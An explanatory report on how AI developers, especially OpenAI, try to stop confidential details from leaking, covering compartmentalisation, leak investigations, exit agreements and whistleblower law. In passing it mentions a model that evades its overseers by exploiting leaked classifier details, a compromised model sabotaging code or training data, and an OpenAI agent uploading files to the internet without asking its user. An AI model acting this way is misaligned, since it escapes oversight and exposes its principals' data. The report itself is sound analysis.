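# How AI developers try to stop confidential details of their models and deployments from leaking

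## What AI developers keep confidential and how it gets out

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, publish a lot about their products but withhold more. A customer who uses a model through an app or a programming interface sees its inputs and outputs. The company mostly keeps confidential how it trained the model, what software monitors it for misuse, which newer models its own engineers already use, and what has gone wrong recently. In this report, "deployment details" are non-public facts about how a company builds, serves, guards, monitors and uses a model, and about how its customers use it. A leak happens when confidential information reaches someone the company did not authorise to have it, whether by intent or by accident.

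### What developers hide, and from whom

The best-known secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that together determine its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, treats weight theft as a separate problem. Anyone who copies the file of weights can run the model immediately. But the file is enormous, nobody can pass it on in conversation, and a company can keep it on a few guarded servers, whereas its other secrets are spread more widely.

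Training methods are the hardest to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are found in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and the important ones may be short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at the team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights give the thief one model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Rival developers and well-funded states are therefore likely to benefit, at the expense of the company that paid for the research. People disagree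 about how much the public loses. The RAND team took no position on which methods should stay secret, though they noted that some might make dangerous capabilities easier to reach.

Facts about unreleased models are worth most to competitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders should learn about the models that developers use for their own research and engineering. A rival that hears of a new training run long before release learns something about the company's strategy. If the rival hears that the company has moved much of its computing power to internal research, it may speed up its own work in response, so the harm can spread beyond the company whose information leaked.

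The danger of leaking information about safety measures depends on which details get out. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A description of the principles a company trains into its model seldom shows anyone how to defeat them, but details of how a classifier (a program that sorts requests into acceptable and dangerous) works may show people how to defeat it. Such a leak helps people who want to misuse the model, and might also help a model that has learned to evade its overseers. The resulting misuse harms its victims as well as the developer.

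Developers also say little about which tasks they give their models internally, how long the models work without supervision, and what share of the models' changes to training code a person checks. Disclosing these details could let competitors copy a clever workflow, and a company that lets its models run with little oversight could face embarrassment or a regulator's questions. Yet outsiders have good reason to ask, because a faulty or compromised model with access to the company's systems could put vulnerabilities into its code or spoil the data used to train the next model.

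Disclosing an incident similarly hurts the developer's reputation, while the warning benefits nearly everyone else. Some disclosure is already compulsory. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. These reports go to authorities rather than the public, so a regulator may know about an incident that customers don't.

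The case for confidentiality is simplest for customer records, which include account details, prompts, uploaded files and the dates and times of use. Fraudsters, blackmailers and a customer's competitors can profit from a leak, and the customers harmed could not have prevented it. Outsiders can usually judge a model's safety without knowing who its customers are.

### Four ways out

Staff are the first channel for leaks. The RAND team drew on twenty specialists in AI and security, and those at its workshop repeatedly ranked human sources as the top threat. Some employees leak on purpose, for money, for a new employer or for a cause. Others talk too freely at a conference or over dinner, sometimes to a stranger who asks friendly technical questions to get information. Former employees take what they know with them and may not realise that some of it belongs to the company. The ranking rests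 on a small group's judgment rather than a count of actual leaks, but it is plausible because security scanners can't detect ideas that a person remembers.

The second way details leak is through contractors and evaluators. Data suppliers, software vendors and outside testers need some access to do their work, and the developer does not manage the systems where they store what they learn or the colleagues they share it with. Evaluators must also report their findings to others, so much of the argument about them is over how their reports are worded.

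The third channel is the company's own publications, which include research papers, marketing material, code and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards). An author can include too much, or a careful reader can work out something confidential by combining details that are harmless separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders might partly infer a new model's architecture (its internal design) from published benchmark scores. Unapproved drafts of talks and grant applications carry the same risk.

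Finally, a running service constantly produces information that can leak. It automatically records telemetry, which is data about its use, such as accounts, devices, times, errors and sometimes prompts. A company may store this data in a database or send it to a supplier, and one wrong setting can expose it to outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier RAND finding that more than 11 per cent of reported data breaches in the United States involved unintentional disclosure by the breached organisation itself. Information can also leak without a breach. Response time or message size can act as a side channel, an unintended signal that lets an observer infer something hidden. Researchers with ordinary access to OpenAI's programming interface have also used its models' answers to reconstruct one of their internal components, the embedding matrix, which turns pieces of text into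 numbers.

### Four kinds of control

The most direct defence is to limit access, so that fewer people and machines hold the secret. Compartmentalisation restricts knowledge of a project to named people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle of their scheme, which has five levels of protection. The lowest is meant to stop an amateur with $1,000, and the highest a state willing to spend up to $1 billion. At the second level, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. The third adds formal lists and codewords, and the fourth separates compartments by encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments, which hinders AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas. Compartments can also fail in a new way, when an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase shows an engineer a passage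 from a file that the engineer has no right to open.

A company can also monitor and restrict the data that leaves its systems. Data-loss-prevention software inspects outgoing files and messages, and administrators can forbid removable drives or block copying and screenshots. Egress control limits which data and connections may leave the network; under "deny by default", the network blocks everything that hasn't been approved. These measures help protect files, but they can't stop an engineer from sharing a method from memory.

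After a leak, the company can try to trace the source and punish whoever was responsible. Investigators begin with the access log, a record of who opened which file, message or system, and when. They may also watermark documents or set a canary trap, giving each suspect a slightly different version of a text so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. The company may then fire or sue the person responsible, and prosecutors may bring charges. These measures can't make the information secret again, so they are useful mainly as a deterrent. Access logs are also limited as evidence because they don't record who talked about a file.

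AI developers use contracts to protect the confidential knowledge in people's heads, which software can't protect. Employees and suppliers sign confidentiality agreements, and exit procedures remind departing staff of their duties. But a contract only helps if the company learns of the breach and a court will enforce the agreement. A vaguely worded contract may also keep people from discussing subjects that were never secret.

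These measures become much more disruptive at higher levels. The RAND team regard the first two levels as ordinary good practice, expect the third to get in the way of daily work, and describe the top two as changing life at an organisation, with searches at the exit, limits on travel and possibly housing on site. Their experts largely agreed on the costs of such measures but disagreed about whether the secrets justified them. The second level includes whistleblower reporting and protection alongside encryption rules, probably because people who can safely raise an alarm internally have less reason to go outside the organisation.

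### Leaks and their neighbours

Several other acts resemble a leak, but the law treats them differently, depending largely on whether the information is a trade secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), section 1839 of Title 18, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Controls against leaks therefore also support later legal claims, since a company that never guarded a fact will struggle to claim it as a trade secret. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, adds that facts an employee has merely memorised may count. In *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk read the category broadly for AI companies,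 including model architectures, training data and deployment strategies.

Criminal theft is narrower than leaking. The U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets* requires that a person intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intend or know that this will injure the owner. An engineer who accidentally leaves a confidential document on a train has leaked it but hasn't stolen it. Misappropriation falls between the two. The Code defines it to include disclosing a trade secret without consent while knowing that it came with a duty of secrecy.

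Whistleblowing is the disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger, and the law protects it only when certain people disclose certain subjects to certain recipients. Authorised disclosure is disclosure the company has agreed to. In early 2026, for instance, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes.

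Distillation, training one model on another model's outputs, fits none of these headings well. The copier may be a paying customer who obtained every answer through ordinary use of the service, and receives no confidential documents. The Code excludes reverse engineering from the "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret but includes misrepresentation. A customer who lied to get an account is therefore in a weaker legal position than one who did not, though either may have broken the terms of service.

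Suppose an engineer knows that a safety monitor, a program that checks a company's own AI agents for dangerous actions, stopped working for a week.

Someone who gives confidential details to a journalist without permission has leaked them. They may consider this whistleblowing, and readers may agree, but telling the press generally carries more legal risk than telling a public authority. A theft charge would be hard to sustain if they only wanted to warn people and didn't intend anyone to profit.

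If the company tells a regulator about the failure, the disclosure is authorised and perhaps compulsory. If the engineer reports it against the company's wishes, her report is both a leak, by the definition above, and whistleblowing. A company rule against every unauthorised disclosure would forbid reports that the law protects.

Whether staff may share something with an evaluator depends on the terms of access, which may allow it in a scheduled interview but forbid it in a private message that evening. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after suspecting them of leaking to an outside researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*; all three deny sharing confidential information.

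Leaking to a rival is the easiest case to condemn, but whether it is illegal may depend on what was leaked. If the engineer hands over the monitor's design to win a job, she may well have stolen a trade secret. The fact that the monitor failed is less likely to count as one, because it is not obvious what a competitor could build with it. If the fault hasn't been fixed, an attacker could do more with that information than any rival could.

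### When the secret is also the danger

Details of the monitor's failure embarrass its owner but help others judge the risk. This conflict is sharper for a model's architecture, which is among the most valuable things a developer has and can also determine whether people are able to read the model's reasoning as it works. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers, who named this overlap as a key sticking point. Under the agreement Reuters describes, six METR employees may use Anthropic's internal systems, but architecture, customer data and legally privileged material are off limits. Anthropic may also require narrow redactions before others see a report, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

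Charnock and colleagues propose easing the conflict by giving the public a general summary and giving regulators and trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. They think this deals with most of the risk. The argument is strong for safeguards, since an evaluator can test a classifier without publishing instructions for beating it. The proposal helps a company less if its secret is that its practices are poor. They concede that regulators may still dislike what they read in a confidential report, that pressure to publish may discourage a company from examining itself too closely, and that outsiders without access to the systems can hardly verify what the company tells them.

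The controls that developers can apply differ with the channel:

| Channel | Limit access | Watch what leaves | Trace and punish | Bind by contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Named project lists | Scans of outgoing files, no removable drives | Access logs, canary traps, dismissal | Confidentiality and exit agreements |
| Contractors and evaluators | Narrow accounts, excluded subjects | Review and redaction of reports | Logs of their accounts, loss of access | Confidentiality and publication terms |
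| Publications | Sensitive detail kept from drafts | Review before release | Little use against an honest mistake | Publication rules for staff and partners |
| Running service | Locked databases, less data collected | Less detail in responses | Query logs, closed accounts | Terms of service, supplier contracts |

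## OpenAI's restricted projects and its searches for leakers

OpenAI has used most of these controls on its own staff. Between 2024 and 2026 it dismissed people it suspected of leaking, hired investigators, closed some research projects to most employees and began using a version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of press stories. Much of this account comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and OpenAI has confirmed only parts of it.

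### Investigators and the first dismissals

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told employees in April and also informed the board, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* (2024), which relays a New York Times report. They kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no foreign government ties. More information got out that November, when the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

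By January 2024 OpenAI was advertising for an *Insider Risk Investigator*, at $225,000 to $275,000 a year, to find insider threats "by correlating data from various sources", investigate them with the legal and personnel departments, and oversee data-loss-prevention software. OpenAI presented the job as part of a commitment it had made to the White House. MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers* drew attention to the advertisement in February, and OpenAI later deleted it, as Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* noted.

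Applicants needed to know two kinds of software. Security information and event management systems gather records from logins, file servers and email so that an investigator can search them together. User behaviour analytics learns each account's normal activity and flags departures from it. It would flag an engineer who usually opens 30 files a day and copies 3,000 one night, but not one who reads a single memo her job requires her to read and then describes it to a reporter.

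OpenAI has also advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to automate the detection and investigation of insider threats from end to end. OpenAI wants someone who can use AI in security work and balance preventive controls against the friction they cause. A third post, *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, involves watching news outlets, social media and public records for signs of insider risk ("open source" here means publicly available). Someone in that job might be the first to notice confidential information in a press article.

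In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was on the superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. Silicon UK relayed that the firings followed an internal investigation, but it was not clear what either man had allegedly leaked.

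Aschenbrenner gave his side soon afterwards in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, he said, he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do whatever a human mind can. After removing a reference to a future computing cluster, he sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he described as normal practice at the company then. The document still contained a link to internal slides, but outsiders couldn't open it. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He did not think this was sensitive, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for the superalignment team's work.

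He said a lawyer asked him about his views on AI progress, whether the government should be involved, what he had done during the board crisis, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. According to him, investigators then spoke to colleagues and went through everything he had done on OpenAI's systems before finding the document. They accused him of being unforthcoming because he hadn't at first remembered who received it. He answered that it was more than six months old and that he had sent it openly, as a Google document, from his work email address.

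If that is accurate, the search succeeded because he had hidden nothing. Someone who photographs a screen with a personal phone leaves no such trail. A search of company records therefore tends to find careless leakers and people who thought they were allowed to share, and to miss those who planned ahead. Whether Aschenbrenner's document was a leak depends on what OpenAI permitted in 2023, and he says the unwritten rules were looser than the ones the company later applied to him.

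Aschenbrenner also connects his dismissal to an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing model weights and important methods. He titled it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters investigation from November 2026. He told Patel that he sent the memo to some board members after a major security incident and received an official warning for it. When OpenAI fired him, he said, it told him that this warning was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

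OpenAI disputes this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised "did not lead to his separation", Silicon UK reported. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner says the security incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, but the spokeswoman said OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board before he joined. The two sides may be describing different incidents, or he may have learned of the breach late. Aschenbrenner may have been free to tell his side only because he had refused to sign an exit agreement, giving up equity worth close to $1 million.

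### Tents, fingerprints and offline computers

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had overhauled its security. The company began tightening controls the previous year and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI said DeepSeek had built partly by distillation. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* also mentions closer vetting of staff and a growing security team. OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey, a former Palantir security head, as its chief information security officer and appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board. According to Design & Reuse, OpenAI told the newspaper that the overhaul was not a response to any single incident.

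That reply is plausible, because most of the measures would do nothing against distillation, which needs only a customer account. The controls on offices, projects and networks are aimed at insiders and at outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. OpenAI dealt with distillation separately.

OpenAI calls its form of compartmentalisation "tenting". Employees cleared for a project may see its code and data and discuss it with each other, while everyone else is kept out. The company used the system in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, staff knew the project as Strawberry, and only those cleared for it could talk about it in shared office space. Because tenting uses a formal list and a codename, it sits at about RAND's third level, the lowest that RAND expected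 to interfere with daily work.

OpenAI's restrictions on project access made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). An engineer outside a project might have needed only one interface or test result from it, but could get it only by being admitted to the entire project. OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular parts they needed. This made the work easier, but OpenAI had to keep many smaller access lists instead of one, and each new exception gave another person something to leak.

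Tenting stops gossip and idle curiosity, and it limits what a hacker can reach through one stolen account. It can't stop a member of the tent from talking, but it narrows the search for the source afterwards. If a fact known only inside an 80-person tent leaks, investigators can focus on those 80 people and anyone they told, instead of the whole company.

It is less clear how much of OpenAI's work was inside tents. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that it stored most of its code in one large repository, and that anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI responded that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither model weights nor critical details of the models. Both accounts can be true, since a company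 can restrict its most important projects and leave many others open. The people Reuters interviewed said that the repository's size and disorder may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now search through it.

In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. They reported the breach to OpenAI, which thanked them. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service using the same route would not have reported it, and the access log would have shown the employees' names.

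OpenAI's other measures protect places, machines and connections. Fingerprint readers control entry to certain parts of its offices, opening the door only if the print matches that of someone authorized to enter. This keeps out an outsider with a stolen or borrowed badge, and it records who entered more reliably than a badge alone. It doesn't prevent leaks by people who are allowed in, or stop someone from following them through the door.

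OpenAI also keeps some of its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. A remote hacker can't reach such a computer directly, and programs on it can't send files out, so a thief has to get physically close and carry the information away on a drive, in a photograph or from memory. Isolation suits stored copies and unreleased work better than a live product, because a model that answers customers has to be on computers that receive their requests.

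For internal systems that do need connections, OpenAI adopted deny-by-default egress control, so employees must request approval for new destinations. This can stop malware from sending stolen files to its operator, and it stops engineers from uploading datasets to personal storage accounts, whether out of malice or haste.

The rule is less effective against leaks through approved routes. Staff need email and code-hosting services, and they can send confidential text through either. The rule also depends on the security of the tools inside the network. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed some internal tools, including the enclosed environments where researchers stress-test new models, and that employees modified these tools without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly. AI agents with access to internal systems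 can now leak information too. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* mentions OpenAI's disclosure that one agent had uploaded files to the internet without asking its user.

More security also takes engineers away from other work. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, the executive in charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. Will DePue, a researcher who had resigned that April, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI said that it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The reassignment suggests OpenAI was willing to give up some speed, though the move came after the July intrusion and years of internal complaints.

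### Tracing an article back to its readers

All these controls try to keep information in. In February 2026 The Information described a tool that OpenAI uses once information has got out. Its security staff have a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' email and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. The account rests on one person familiar with the matter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* sets out the steps:

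1. A news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears.
2. The security team gives the text of the article to the special ChatGPT.
3. The tool searches for files and message channels that contain the published information.
4. It lists them, shows who had access to each one, and suggests possible sources of the leak.

An investigator could do this by hand, but more slowly. Reporters seldom copy a document word for word, so a search for exact phrases may find nothing, but a language model can match a paraphrase with the original. OpenAI has not said how the tool works. The Decoder suggested that it might be related to an internal agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented. That agent lets employees analyse data in ordinary language and draws on Slack messages and Google documents.

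The last step covers both permission lists, which show everyone who could have opened a file, and access logs, which show only the accounts that did. Palazzolo reports in *to catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* that the tool compares articles with access logs, which should give much shorter lists. The difference matters a lot on Slack, because the permission list for a channel open to all staff includes every employee. The Information has described OpenAI as a 3,000-person company where everyone uses Slack constantly to discuss their work.

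To find a leak from any tent, the tool must be able to read material in all of them. This removes the separation that tenting is meant to provide, at least for the tool and its operators. Anyone who took control of the tool could also use it to search the company's secrets.

The Decoder said it was unclear whether OpenAI had caught anyone with the tool, and no success has been reported since. The tool may still be useful, because a company has little reason to publicise how it identified a leaker, and staff may leak less if they think it works. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often it identifies the right person.

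### Three documents and 3,000 employees

In a hypothetical case, an article about an unreleased model gives its launch month, describes its safety filter and states its computing budget. The tool finds each fact in a different file. Of the company's 3,000 employees, 240 opened the launch plan, 300 opened the filter design and 300 opened the budget. Investigators then look for anyone who opened all three.

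If opening one file had no bearing on whether someone opened another, the calculation would be

3,000 × 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 2.4.

About two people would remain. Three weak clues, each pointing to hundreds of employees, would almost identify the source.

But employees don't choose files at random. Suppose a 60-person team is building the model, and all 60 opened the launch plan, the filter design and the budget as part of their job. All of them will be on the list of people who opened all three files. Among the other 2,940 employees, 180 opened the launch plan, 240 the filter design and 240 the budget. If opening one file is unrelated to opening another, about one of these employees will have opened all three by chance, bringing the list to about 61 names.

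More leaked files from the same team wouldn't help, because the same 60 people would have opened them. A file from an unrelated project would narrow the search much more. The remaining names might then be mostly people whose work crosses projects, such as executives, their assistants and the security staff themselves.

The calculation also assumes that the reporter had only one source. If one person told the reporter about the launch and another described the budget, then perhaps nobody opened everything, or only innocent people did. Reporters often try to confirm a story with several people, so this is not unusual.

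Conversations between employees make the list of people who opened all three files even less reliable. Suppose the leaker opened the launch plan and the budget but heard about the safety filter over lunch. She won't be on the list. To include her, investigators have to consider everyone who opened at least two of the files, or at least one if she might have heard two of the facts from colleagues.

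| What the source opened | Names if reading is unrelated | Names if a 60-person team shares every file |
|---|---|---|
| All three files | about 2 | about 61 |
| At least two | about 73 | about 107 |
| At least one | about 764 | about 672 |
| Possibly none | 3,000 | 3,000 |

If the leaker learned everything in conversation, the logs contain no evidence of it, but the tool still produces a list of people, none of whom is the leaker.

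In an October 2026 criminal case, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that Alfozan is presumed innocent unless convicted.

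A recorder like this could capture a secret without anyone opening a file. If the recording had reached a newspaper, a search of access logs would have pointed to people who had read the related documents, and perhaps to the executives at the meeting. Prosecutors describe mostly physical evidence: camera footage of Alfozan near a room he had no authority to enter, and a second, similar recorder in a bag that also held his identity card. The complaint also says that he had used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the leadership sat, and that an account linked to his spouse had asked a chatbot how to build a recorder. Logs are less likely to help identify someone who listens without having to look anything up first.

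### False alarms

Some software lists readers and also flags employees whose behaviour looks suspicious. A system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent employees would flag about 30 innocent people in a company of 3,000 with one leaker. Even if it always flagged the leaker too, each of the roughly 31 people flagged would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being guilty. If the source was a contractor, or a hacker using a stolen account, every flagged employee would be innocent. To average fewer than one wrongly flagged employee per search, OpenAI would need an error rate below about 1 in 3,000.

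The same check is more useful after other evidence has shortened the list. Among the 60 members of the hypothetical team, a 1 per cent error rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. This only helps if the leaker is on the team and the check uses different evidence from that used to shorten the list. Flagging people for opening the three files would not narrow the list further, because everyone on the team opened them.

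Investigators therefore need evidence beyond the logs, such as a message to a reporter, and messages that would prove a leak are often on personal devices. That may be why OpenAI asked three researchers to unlock their own phones during a search for a leaker in September 2026. It later dismissed all three. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* traces the search to a press article about a new model.

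## OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws that protect disclosure

An employer has less hold over people who have left, because it can no longer threaten to dismiss them. Until May 2024, OpenAI instead asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity (a stake in the company) that they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of it becoming public, but former staff still had to keep the company's information confidential, and it was unclear whom they could warn about a danger if no law had been broken.

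### A promise never to criticise

Employees of Silicon Valley startups often expect most of their pay to come as equity, which vests, or becomes theirs, in stages. They tend to consider vested equity as safe as salary already in the bank. But to keep their vested equity, people who left OpenAI had to sign a general release, which normally means giving up legal claims against an employer. OpenAI's release also contained a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company.

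Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The agreements barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Because the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees kept quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

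Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign. Few employees could easily afford to refuse, and only those who did were free to talk about the terms.

The day after Vox's article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that he had not known about the provision and that it should not have been in the exit papers, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. Altman had signed them, though that doesn't prove he had read every clause. Even if OpenAI never used this power, a former employee with millions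 of dollars at stake had good reason to keep quiet.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The release applied to one-sided agreements, in which only the employee had made that promise. It did not permit anyone to publish confidential information.

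In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, they complained that sweeping secrecy agreements stopped them from speaking up and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not illegal. The Information reported that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, to investigate OpenAI's exit policy.

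### What a confidentiality agreement can enforce

The exit papers combined a confidentiality agreement with a non-disparagement agreement. The confidentiality agreement restricts information, so a former employee may not reveal the design of an unreleased model even to praise it. Because the non-disparagement agreement restricts negative opinions, even about public facts, a former employee could have lost her equity under the old exit papers for saying that the tests in a system card on OpenAI's website were too short, though this would reveal nothing secret. The need to protect secrets therefore can't justify a lifelong ban on criticism.

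A company can use a confidentiality agreement to protect unpublished code, research results, customer records and other information employees learn at work. If an employee breaks the agreement, the company can dismiss her, sue for damages or ask a court to order her to stop. The company can't use the agreement to make public facts secret again, and in many cases it can't punish her for a report that the law protects.

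SB 53, California's frontier AI law, forbids developers to make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents certain employees from making protected reports, according to the text on FindLaw. An agreement that bans all disclosure outside the company therefore needs an exception for these reports. Employees who don't know about the exception may obey the ban anyway, so developers must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send one to each covered employee every year.

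### Who may tell whom

Whistleblower law in the United States is a mix of state and federal rules, each of which protects only certain people, reporting on certain subjects to certain recipients. A report can fail to qualify for protection on any of these points, even if it is true.

| Law | Who may report | On what subject | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A violation of law | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it |
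| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | A suspected violation of law, where the report contains a trade secret | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal |
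| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | A possible violation of securities law | SEC staff |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer |

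SB 53 partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter, because it protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. But this protection covers only a "covered employee", defined in the text on FindLaw as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI, a legal research institute, gives two readings of that phrase in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It might include everyone who works on information security, since theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, or only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually have to decide, so for now some employees who want to report must first guess whether the law protects them.

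The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't fit the second category, however much damage it does. LawAI contrasts the threshold with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. An engineer who has just found a fault can seldom estimate how many people it might kill.

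Other employees have to show that they reported a violation. SB 53 made this easier by giving developers new legal duties. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must follow their published safety frameworks and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports to a government agency what she reasonably believes is a violation of these rules. This may matter more in practice than the protection for warnings about catastrophes, since it is easier to compare a company's conduct with its published promises than to predict a disaster.

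SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. A covered employee must first show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows why the burden of proof matters. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She denied any discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right from the timing alone. SB 53's protection for warnings about danger might not cover her, because a threat to children's safety isn't necessarily a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

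An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover damages and may recover her legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A private lawsuit is therefore the greater threat to a large developer, but the employee has to bring it herself.

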